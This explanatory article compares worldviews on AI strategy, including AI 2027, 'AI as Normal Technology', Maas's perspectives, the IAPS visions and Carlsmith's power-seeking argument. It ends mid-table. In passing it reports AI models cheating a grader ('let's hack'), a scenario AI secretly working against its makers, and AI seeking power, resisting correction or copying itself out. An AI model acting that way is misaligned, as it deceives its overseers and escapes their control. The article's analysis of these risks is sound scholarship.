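# Methods for articulating and comparing competing worldviews on AI strategy

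## Worldviews on AI strategy and what it takes to compare them

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies, funders and researchers should prepare for AI systems far more capable than today's. People in the field disagree sharply. Some want states to limit the most powerful systems to a few actors, or to slow their development. Others want many firms and agencies to have them, because they see concentration itself as the danger. Such recommendations usually rest on a worldview, a connected set of beliefs about how AI will develop, what it will do and what people can do about it. Most of these beliefs concern events that have not happened, so researchers can't check them directly and instead use indirect methods to write worldviews down, compare them and test them. They map the positions people hold, assign probabilities to the steps of an argument, survey experts, stage debates,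 bring opposed forecasters together, write scenarios of how the future might unfold, play those scenarios out as games and score old predictions against what happened.

A worldview contains several kinds of belief. Some are about present facts, such as how much of the working week people now spend using AI. Others are forecasts, such as the year in which AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers. Others are about causal mechanisms, such as what makes AI systems improve and how improvements in the laboratory reach the economy. A worldview also includes values. Two people who agree on every probability may still want different laws, because one counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent, while the other holds that a state may not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Both examples of values come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay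 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They list the components of a worldview a little differently, as assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools (the methods a person trusts for finding things out), predictions and possibly values. They argue that these reinforce each other and form "a tight bundle".

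The Cosmos Institute tries to explain these bundles in *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*. It argues that the evidence about AI fits more than one conclusion, and that people fill the gap with philosophy, political intuition or tribal identity. Their answers then tend to correlate. For example, people who favour early, precautionary regulation often also hold that a machine of any intelligence could have any goal, though neither belief entails the other. The institute attributes this to temperament but offers no survey data. If it is right, anyone describing a worldview has to list its beliefs and show which depend on which.

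### Two worldviews from April 2025

On 3 April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario written with the help of about 25 role-play exercises. They expect the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, driven by AI that does AI research. In the scenario, a fictional American company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and, by December, artificial superintelligence, defined as "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". By September 2027 AI labour has sped up the company's algorithmic progress about fiftyfold. The main danger is misalignment. Training rewards the AI for succeeding at its tasks and looking honest, so it ends up with goals its makers did not intend and secretly works against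 them, while a race with China makes it hard to stop development. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also worry about who would hold the power that such systems confer. The scenario has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. They recommend neither as a roadmap, though they think slowing down is the better choice at the point where the endings diverge.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, at Columbia University, later the same month. They offer "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because there are speed limits at each stage: researchers invent methods, developers turn these into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits then change around them. Their chief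 historical example is electricity, whose productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station because owners first had to redesign their factories. They worry most about systemic dangers, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy, which arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They favour resilience (improving society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes), along with research and reporting that reduce uncertainty, and reject nonproliferation (measures such as licences and export controls that limit who can obtain powerful AI). A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, makes the case more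 starkly, arguing that unless governments invest heavily in resilience, events will force them into more onerous and less effective measures.

The deepest difference is probably over how AI improves. *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two in the newsletter Second Thoughts, observes that in AI 2027 superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas for Narayanan and Kapoor each advance depends on lessons that come only from real use. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of experience and better software, but safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of trials, and the process took about two decades. The AI 2027 scenario requires AI research to be enough like chess for the loop to run quickly. It does not require the same of the whole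 economy at the outset, since the AI workforce that comes out of the laboratory is supposed to deal with the rest.

### Why the pair is hard to compare

The two teams use some of the same words for different things. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors call an AI system superhuman, they are comparing it with the best human. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the wrong comparison, because human power has always come from tools. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated aids, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interest. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that evolution had no particular reason to bring human forecasting ability to its maximum. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a biological maximum, and that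 better data, training and tools also improve human performance. Both sides could be right, because Alexander is talking about the abilities humans evolved, while Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about what humans can do with training and tools.

The word "normal" causes similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal despite its consequences, and they do not think that powerful technologies have predictable effects on society. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned what was normal about AI systems that Narayanan had described, to which chief executives could hand over most of their big decisions. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their newsletter that "AI as Technology" would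 have been the better title in an ideal world.

A second obstacle is that the near-term predictions overlap. The AI Futures Project's scenario has AI agents making mistakes and struggling to find widespread use in mid-2025, and the American defence department still integrating AI slowly in late 2026 because of bureaucracy. Both predictions also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. When the AI Futures Project asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much as it did in 2025. The overlap is not complete, since the scenario also has the stock market rising 30% in 2026 and turmoil in the job market for junior programmers, but an ordinary technology boom might cause those too. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that they mostly extrapolated straight lines for 2025 and 2026, and that the effects of AI on AI research start to compound in 2027. Even then,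 the scenario's AI company keeps its best models to itself, so the public would not see most of the evidence for some months.

Much of the news from the early years should therefore not have changed anyone's views much, but it did. Interest in the normal-technology essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, called the surge strange. They predict slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a weak product is not evidence for their view, nor would a breakthrough be evidence against it. Their position is consistent, but it means the comparison can't draw on the kind of event that the public and the press watch most closely.

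When both sides do look at the same evidence, they interpret it through their own assumptions. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of coding tasks they can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The AI Futures Project extended this trend, with allowances for the gap between METR's tasks and real work, to forecast when its superhuman coder would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) track progress in methods but are weak evidence of usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which they consider very weak evidence that it can practise law. They add that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional work. Faster growth on METR's measure would therefore strengthen the AI Futures Project's case without weakening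 Narayanan and Kapoor's.

The two sides also interpret deception by AI systems differently. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. They take this as a sign that AI systems may already be learning to look good to their trainers while disregarding what the trainers want. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem on which developers have the advantage of being able to examine a model's internals. Choosing between these two careful readings would require knowing how deception responds to sustained efforts to remove it as models grow more capable, which a list of incidents does not show.

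### Four requirements for a useful write-up

A written worldview is useful for comparison if it is distinct from its rivals, its parts fit together, it has consequences for action, and readers can tell from it what would count against it. The two worldviews from April 2025 meet these requirements unevenly.

It is hard to state a worldview in a way that distinguishes it from its rivals. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society, so benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They admit that many readers find this almost tautological. Someone who believes in fast progress could accept the claim and add that an AI workforce will complete every step of the chain in months. The view is distinct because it also claims that many of the limits on AI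 lie outside the systems, where better design cannot remove them. The dates in AI 2027 don't make its worldview distinct either, because someone who expects the same sequence of events in 2035 shares that worldview and disagrees about timing.

The AI Futures Project states openly how some of its claims depend on others. In its scenario, AI systems come to reason in strings of numbers that humans cannot read. If they were still reasoning in mostly faithful English when they automated AI research, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the team says its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". Narayanan and Kapoor are less consistent about whether the parts of a worldview depend on each other. They warn people looking for a middle ground that mixing the two worldviews may yield an incoherent hodgepodge, but in the same guide they say that their economic and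 safety arguments hardly overlap and that a person can accept one set without the other. The second statement seems better supported. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, and also to be very hard to control, holds a coherent position that neither team describes.

"AI as Normal Technology" is much stronger than "AI 2027" on what to do. In the essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies by how they would fare if the essay is wrong. Early warning systems, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government help whatever AI turns out to be. Releasing models openly and spreading regulation across several agencies help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Kokotajlo and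 his co-authors left their recommendations for later work. Mixing prescription with prediction makes the essay harder to test, though. Second Thoughts reduces it to one prediction, that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people will not give up supervising AI. If people did give up supervising it and disaster followed, it would be unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor had been wrong or whether nobody had taken their advice.

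Both teams have difficulty saying what would count against their view. A missed date counts only a little against the AI Futures Project's worldview, and how much depends on the spread of the forecast around it. The year 2027 was only the single most likely one in the forecast, the median dates were later, and the team thought it plausible that the crucial stretch could run up to five times slower or faster. In July 2025 it moved its median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when any particular one is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor did make predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but conceded that these still needed care to make them precise. They also call the rate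 at which people adopt new AI applications a key metric, but don't name a rate that would show them to be mistaken.

### Basic terms

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger issue. For example, whether AI systems can improve themselves in an accelerating loop is a crux for Alexander but not for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain even if they could. The answer to a shared crux would change both sides' views, but written exchanges have not been a good way to find one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six theses in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including slow diffusion and the claim that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Alexander's response mostly talked past them. They reported better results from moderated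 conversations, and the two teams later wrote a joint statement of what they agree on.

Operationalising a vague claim means turning it into a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting site, did this for "human-machine intelligence parity" by asking about performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that such a watered-down definition reveals little about the effects of AI. Making a question precise enough to judge often means that it is no longer quite the question people were arguing about.

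A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event assuming another has happened. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumed that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimated when superintelligence would arrive. Someone who thinks that date absurd can still assume it and estimate what would follow, which separates a dispute about timing from a dispute about mechanism.

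A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* describes Lifland as a superforecaster and ranks him first on a forecasting initiative run by RAND, an American research organisation. Such a record is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, but weaker evidence of skill on questions about AI several decades ahead.

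## Maps of positions drawn by analysts

Comparing AI 2027 with "AI as Normal Technology" covers only two of the many positions in the field. To cover more, some analysts draw a map of positions. They read essays, research papers and manifestos, talk to people who work on AI policy, sort the views they find into groups, and describe each group under the same headings.

An analyst usually begins by choosing strategic parameters, the features of the technical or political situation on which the choice of strategy depends, such as how soon very powerful AI will arrive and how far governments will cooperate. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the term from Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance and international law, who describes people's differing views of these parameters as the cruxes behind their differing strategies. Next the analyst groups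 views that tend to occur together and describes each group using the same template, so that readers can compare them item by item. The analyst also has to choose how many groups to use, and analysts working on much the same debate have ended up with three, nine and fifteen.

### Maas's template and its fifteen perspectives

The map with fifteen groups is Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), which drew on more than two years of conversations with people in the field. By transformative AI he means systems with extreme and practically irreversible effects on society, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or worse. He thought researchers often did not know which assumptions lay behind their colleagues' choice of work, and he distinguished three things the field might want. Strategic clarity means having at least one worked-out account of how actions taken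 now would lead to a good outcome. Strategic consensus means that nearly everyone shares the same account. Strategic coherence means that people who follow different accounts at least do not undermine each other's work. Maas argued that the field needs clarity but might do well without consensus, provided it has coherence. On this view, a map is useful even if it changes nobody's mind, because people can use it to find where their plans conflict.

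Under Maas's template, an analyst records what adherents of a perspective assume about the technology and governance, along with their theory of victory, or rough story of how things turn out well. The analyst then adds historical analogies and counter-examples, tensions within the perspective, the actions its adherents recommend, and its strengths and drawbacks as an outsider would see them.

Adherents of one perspective, which Maas calls Containing, want states to coordinate so that nobody builds transformative AI, or at least not soon. Their technical assumption would be that researchers are unlikely to make such systems safe in time, and their governance assumption would be that states can agree on limits and catch violators. They would count as victory a world without the systems, or one with decades more to prepare for them. Adherents might cite the treaty that has helped keep most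 countries from building nuclear weapons, while critics might cite the countries that built them anyway. One tension is that the inspections needed to enforce a ban could give a few governments a great deal of power. Recommended actions might include tracking the advanced chips used to train AI. Most of this entry goes beyond Maas's text, which gives only a one-line slogan for each perspective. His series stopped after two posts, before the instalments on individual perspectives.

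The slogans alone distinguish positions that people easily confuse. Adherents of three of the perspectives recommend regulation. Those who hold the Anticipatory perspective want laws today that deal explicitly with future transformative AI. Those who favour Path-setting would regulate today's AI in ways that set good precedents, and those who favour Adaptation-enabling care most that new institutions can adapt later. These recommendations seem to rest on different beliefs about how much anyone can know in advance, though a legislator might hear all three as calls for an AI law. Similarly, the Partisan perspective is to pick one developer or country and help it get to transformative AI first, while the Coalitional perspective is to set up a joint programme so that there is no race.

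Maas also included people who reject the whole enterprise. Adherents of the Prioritarian perspective think that other existential risks deserve more attention, and the fifteenth entry, "Perspective X", is a blank for anything he had not thought of. The Skeptical entry is less successful. It covers people who think transformative AI is impossible, people who deny that long-term effects should take ethical priority and people who think the future is too uncertain to shape. The first view is a forecast, the second a value and the third a claim about what anyone can know. A breakthrough in AI should change the first group's view but not the second's. All three groups recommend waiting to see what happens, so Maas has grouped them here by what they would do, though their beliefs have little in common.

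### What readers objected to

One reader of the post identified with ten of the perspectives and thought people should do more or less everything on the list. The reader preferred to think of the items as ways to make the future go better, such as writing good policy, gaining influence or slowing progress, that anyone can pursue as opportunities arise.

Maas accepted much of this. He agreed that the word "perspective" wrongly suggests that people must pick one, said he meant loosely coherent clusters of views, and thought a mixed portfolio was probably the best response to so much uncertainty. But he pointed out that some of the plans conflict. People with the Anticipatory view would talk openly to policymakers about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), whereas some who favour Path-setting or Network-building would rather avoid the subject.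 Backing one side in a race also makes it harder to bring all sides into a coalition.

His own position helps to explain how someone can hold ten perspectives without contradiction. By default he would pursue a portfolio of six, including research, technical safety work on existing systems, and flexible regulation. If transformative AI were extremely close and the chances of aligning it with its makers' goals were reasonably good, he would switch to the Anticipatory perspective and to Pivotal Engineering, which assumes that researchers will get only one chance to align the first AGI. If alignment looked very unlikely to succeed, he would switch to Containing. On this view, the perspectives are plans for different circumstances. Comparing the rules people use to choose among them is more informative than comparing labels, because two people with the same rule can appear on the map as opponents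 if they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive or how likely alignment is to succeed.

Another reader objected to a table in which Maas had arranged the perspectives by how optimistic they are about technology and about governance. The table seemed to imply that a person with a particular level of each kind of optimism should adopt the strategy in the matching cell. The reader thought that a person's strategy reveals a lot about their optimism, but that many strategies are reasonable for any mixture of optimism and pessimism, and singling one out would take far more dimensions. Maas agreed that the format had many drawbacks and that a scatterplot would be better. The objection seems right. Two people who are equally gloomy about alignment and hopeful about governments may still choose different strategies because one of them cares more about individual liberty, or has contacts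 in a company but not in government.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, published on the Alignment Forum, bases its preferred strategy mainly on how long it will take to develop very powerful AI and how hard it is to align. Cooperative development does best when there is plenty of time and alignment is easy. Seeking a strategic advantage over rivals becomes more viable when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, particularly if cooperation looks unlikely. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, although it is the least feasible of the three. The scheme is clear, but it is most useful to people who know which situation they are in. People who are unsure also have to weigh how bad each mistake would be. Someone who sees only a one in ten chance that alignment is very hard might still prefer a moratorium, on the ground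 that losing control of AI would be far worse than a needless delay. That person would also have to consider that a moratorium could become permanent and deny people the benefits of AI.

A write-up should make clear what would count against it, but Maas's template had no place for this. In a third suggestion, a reader proposed adding, for each perspective, the evidence that should change a person's mind about it, and Maas agreed. His later literature review, LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the field differently, into work that clarifies the problems, identifies the options or proposes policies. That division is easier to apply, since a paper's task is usually plain from its text, but readers can learn little from it about which researchers disagree.

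### From cruxes to policies

Maas's list mixes accounts of the whole transition to powerful AI, such as Containing, with activities that could serve almost any of them, such as Network-building. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a map by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates the two. It starts by asking which policy objectives a person should work towards, and answers that this depends greatly on the person's strategic vision, a high-level account of how the world could get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. It describes nine visions, discusses how feasible each one is, and considers how each would deal with three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the use of AI by a small group to concentrate power.

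The visions differ in how much and in what way governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how states relate to one another. For example, a single government-run project and a market of lightly supervised companies would differ greatly in the first two respects. Because the visions mainly address the three risks, the map suits people who already take those risks seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, would have trouble judging a vision by how well it prevents a takeover.

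According to Delaney and colleagues, a person's views on the cruxes help determine which visions they favour, and those visions in turn inform their policy priorities. The cruxes are empirical uncertainties that affect how achievable and how desirable the visions are, such as the pace of AI progress and how far AI will transform geopolitics. Someone who expects very fast progress, and expects the leading state to gain decisive power over the others, will think that treaties that take ten years to negotiate are unachievable and that being second is dangerous. Visions in which a government takes charge early then become more attractive. Someone who expects slow progress and modest effects on the balance of power has much less reason to accept the risks of a state-run project. The link between cruxes and visions is weaker than the link between visions and policy priorities, because people also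 differ in how much centralised power they can tolerate, and measuring AI progress won't resolve that difference.

The authors use a table to rate each vision by colour for its feasibility and its effects on the key risks. Green means high feasibility or low risk, red means low feasibility or high risk, and yellow means anything in between. They call these ratings subjective. A reader can quickly see what is wrong with a vision, for example that it would work well but is unlikely to happen. It is harder to tell which of two visions is better. For example, the colours do not show whether a vision that is red for feasibility and green for every risk is worth more effort than one that is yellow throughout.

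If feasibility depends on the cruxes, one overall colour per vision combines the vision's merits with the raters' own answers to the cruxes. Someone who expects AI to develop much more slowly than the raters do would need to recolour part of the table before using it. The ratings are the considered opinion of four researchers, and a vision can be clearly set out and still be mistaken.

The map is most useful for assessing policies. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the visions, though the reasons probably differ between visions. If safety depends on a responsible country staying ahead, a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) can quickly erase that lead. If it depends on an international agreement, the same theft gives a dangerous system to someone outside the agreement. People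 who mainly fear misaligned AI have a further reason to want better security, since some measures that keep intruders out may also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself elsewhere. People who want the best models to be openly available have less to gain, because guarding weights that anyone may download achieves little.

A larger American lead over China is more divisive. The IAPS report rates it as less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. In a vision where the United States and its allies reach powerful AI first, a lead is useful because a developer that is a year ahead can spend some months on safety without being overtaken. But a lead can also frighten the country that is behind. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence on its own, and will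 attack its data centres to prevent it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps with missiles. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks this forecast into three claims and two conclusions. If the forecast is right, widening the lead brings an attack closer. Two officials could therefore agree on exactly how much a ban on chip exports would slow China and still disagree about whether to impose it, and more research on the effects of export controls would not resolve their dispute.

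The two objectives are also connected, because better security at American companies makes it harder for China to steal their models and so helps preserve the American lead. Supporters of a balance of power may still want better security, but for them it has a drawback that an analyst would miss by considering each objective separately. To be robust, a policy has to do acceptably well under several worldviews when combined with the government's other policies.

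### Maps with three positions

In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, described three perspectives on what advanced AI will be: a superintelligent agent, an ecology of many different AI systems, or a general-purpose technology like electricity. Dafoe used them more to notice different dangers than to sort people, and the same person can usefully try all three. Someone who pictures a single agent will think about losing control of it, while someone who pictures a general-purpose technology will think about inequality, unemployment and shifts in power between nations.

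In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort people into three doctrines by what they predict, though they accept that many experts hedge. They presented the paper at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences easily. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or be permanently disempowered. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much of the work people do but leave sovereign states and the basic structure of the economy in place.

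Proponents of both the dominance and extinction doctrines expect AI that automates AI research to produce superintelligence, possibly within a few years, and think it could escape human control if nobody solves the alignment problem first. They disagree about whether researchers will solve it in time. A proponent of dominance who became convinced that they won't might therefore go from wanting to win the race to wanting to stop it, without changing any other belief about the technology. Amadori and colleagues also point out that the doctrines could bring countries into conflict. A government that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, and a government that expects only replacement would regard those measures as unnecessary and provocative.

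Individual people fit the scheme less well. The paper names Leopold Aschenbrenner, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun as relatively clear examples of the categories, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears under all three. It draws on his writing about export controls for the dominance doctrine, includes his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe (a figure that also covers deliberate misuse) in its account of extinction, and says that one of his essays can be considered to embody replacement. These views need not be inconsistent, because a person who gives some probability to each outcome has a view about all three doctrines without belonging to any of them.

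The replacement doctrine is also very broad. It includes both LeCun, who doubts that present methods will lead to AGI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has predicted that demand for human labour will disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably belong there too. Its members are united mostly by what they deny. The authors work at Conjecture, an AI company, and at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and analysts may see finer differences among views close to their own. Maas said that his own background in governance and law probably inclined him towards the regulatory perspectives, which are among the most finely divided on his map.

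Science and technology studies, a different tradition, looks at the visions of society that people attach to a technology, which scholars in the field call sociotechnical imaginaries. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three of them by reading one manifesto-like text for each. They chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for people concerned with existential risk; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for those who want to accelerate AI; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of AI's present harms. They asked the same four sets of questions about each text: what the future society looks like, which groups win or lose and which values matter, how AI fits into the history of science, and how much room people have to change course.

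The second set of questions shows that the three texts differ on who should decide, which a map built on timelines and alignment would miss. MIRI looks to coordinated international action and wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets, and presents regulators and sceptics as obstacles. DAIR wants the communities affected by a technology to help design the research, to be paid for that work, and to have the right to refuse the technology altogether. Someone could accept all of MIRI's forecasts and still dislike the concentration of authority that an off switch might need.

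Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This is less convincing. A warning that something will happen unless people act presupposes that they can act, and by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, DAIR's text explicitly challenges the idea that technology follows a set path. Manifestos are also written to mobilise readers, so some of the urgency may come from the genre and not from the worldview. Longer research papers by the same organisations could well be more hedged. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their study as a snapshot, do not claim that it covers every position, and leave the question of how such ideas reach policymakers to later research.

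### Placing people on the map

Most of these maps describe positions and leave readers to work out where a particular writer stands. *A tool for visualizing the worldviews of AI Governance writers*, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an attempt to show them. Its creator had noticed that small differences in two people's assumptions can compound into large differences in their predictions and in how they would govern AI, and had spent a lot of time looking for where such disagreements started. The tool uses the framework of the IAPS report to show where a writer stands on the report's main cruxes and which vision the writer seems to advocate most aggressively. It is meant to get newcomers up to speed before they read the writer's own work.

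The creator warns that the tool does not represent anyone's worldview perfectly, that the scoring still needs correction and that it covers few writers so far. What writers advocate may also differ from what they believe, since they may argue hardest for an idea that others neglect or one that seems politically possible this year. The tool would also show someone with a conditional plan like Maas's as having a single favourite. Two people could check the scoring by scoring the same writer independently and then showing the writer the result. This matters because readers can easily get a worldview wrong when they summarise it, as some did with "AI as Normal Technology".

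None of the maps shows how common each position is. Maas gave each of his perspectives one row, regardless of how many people held it, and left their distribution to a later part of his series. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project that covers companies, think tanks, safety organisations and government, aims to record where these groups stand on questions such as AI's capabilities and the role of public policy. Its makers praise Michel Justen's "A Guide to the AI Tribes" as a taxonomy of ideological camps, but say they have yet to see a map of the whole policy landscape. A list of organisations would still not show how many people hold each view. Researchers would have to survey a sample of people to estimate that, and the groups that emerge from the data may not match the ones an analyst drew.

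Analysts' maps may come to match how people describe their views better over time because people learn the maps. *Unit 3* of BlueDot Impact's AI governance course includes the IAPS report among its resources on "visions of victory". Students who learn the nine visions before forming their own opinions may later describe themselves in those terms. A survey that found the nine groups among these students would therefore be weak evidence that the analysts had originally divided the field correctly.

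## Long reports that put probabilities on an argument

Some researchers write a long report on a single large question, such as whether AI will escape human control. They split their argument into steps and give each step a probability, which shows how likely they think the outcome is and which step they are least sure of. A map can record that someone expects the outcome, but it doesn't show either of these things.

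Around 2019, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of work on AI risk, began building a team to write such reports, which it called worldview investigations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith recalls an early summary of the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation brains use. Tom Davidson wrote on how fast AI would then improve and on whether it could cause explosive economic growth. Carlsmith, a philosopher who eventually led the team, wrote on the risk of catastrophe. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the funder's staff could follow it, and then either accept it or point out the mistake. Their model was GiveWell, which publishes its calculations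 of how much good a charity does per dollar.

Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, advises people attempting this kind of report to try to answer the big question directly and arrive at a number, even though they can't fully justify it and will have to revise it. He also advises them to show rough drafts to other people early, and to tell readers how confident they are in each claim and why. He thinks one-off papers of under 100 pages usually add little to strategic understanding, because they are not thorough enough to persuade anyone or for later work to build on.

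One reader found this odd, since research normally advances through short papers that other people criticise and combine. The reader pointed out that Saif Khan, whose studies of the semiconductor supply chain Muehlhauser had praised, worked in much that way. Muehlhauser replied that this approach rarely succeeds when the papers have different authors, because so much of the context stays in one author's head. He may be right, but that is also a reason to worry about long reports, since outsiders can't check that context. At Muehlhauser's rate of 300 words to a page, Carlsmith's report is about 90 pages long.

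### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A capable AI system with the wrong goal might therefore try to gain power over people and resist their attempts to correct it. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over humans. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070:

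1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
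6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation (95%).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six are true is the product of the probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The running product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three and 14% after four.

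Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. On premise 3, he expects it to be very difficult to make a system safe under all conditions, but he finds it much harder to judge whether developers can make one safe enough for the conditions it will actually meet. On premise 4, he expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and he thinks companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he expects some developers to be careless and others to feel pressure to keep up with them.

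Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the premises. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would have been enough, but so would many other changes, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. When he left Open Philanthropy in late 2025, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. That estimate gives no date by which this would happen and covers more than power-seeking, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

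The premises are also loosely worded. He does not define "strong incentives", and critics later argued about premise 2. One considered it settled because companies were visibly trying to build such systems. Another gave it only about 90%, because some design without all three APS properties might prove more competitive.

Even so, people who reject Carlsmith's probabilities have found his list of premises useful. *Summary*, a condensed version on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the argument as an explanation of the worldview in which the risk is high, and readers can work through it with their own probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which evidence bears on each one.

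### Where the reviewers parted

Twelve reviewers, several of them philosophers, responded to the report, and most gave a probability for every premise. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were at 2% or lower. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, who first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and could revise their answers a last time in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the median of their final answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows these beside his own figures and those of three reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, the philosopher David Thorstad, and Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027.

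| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
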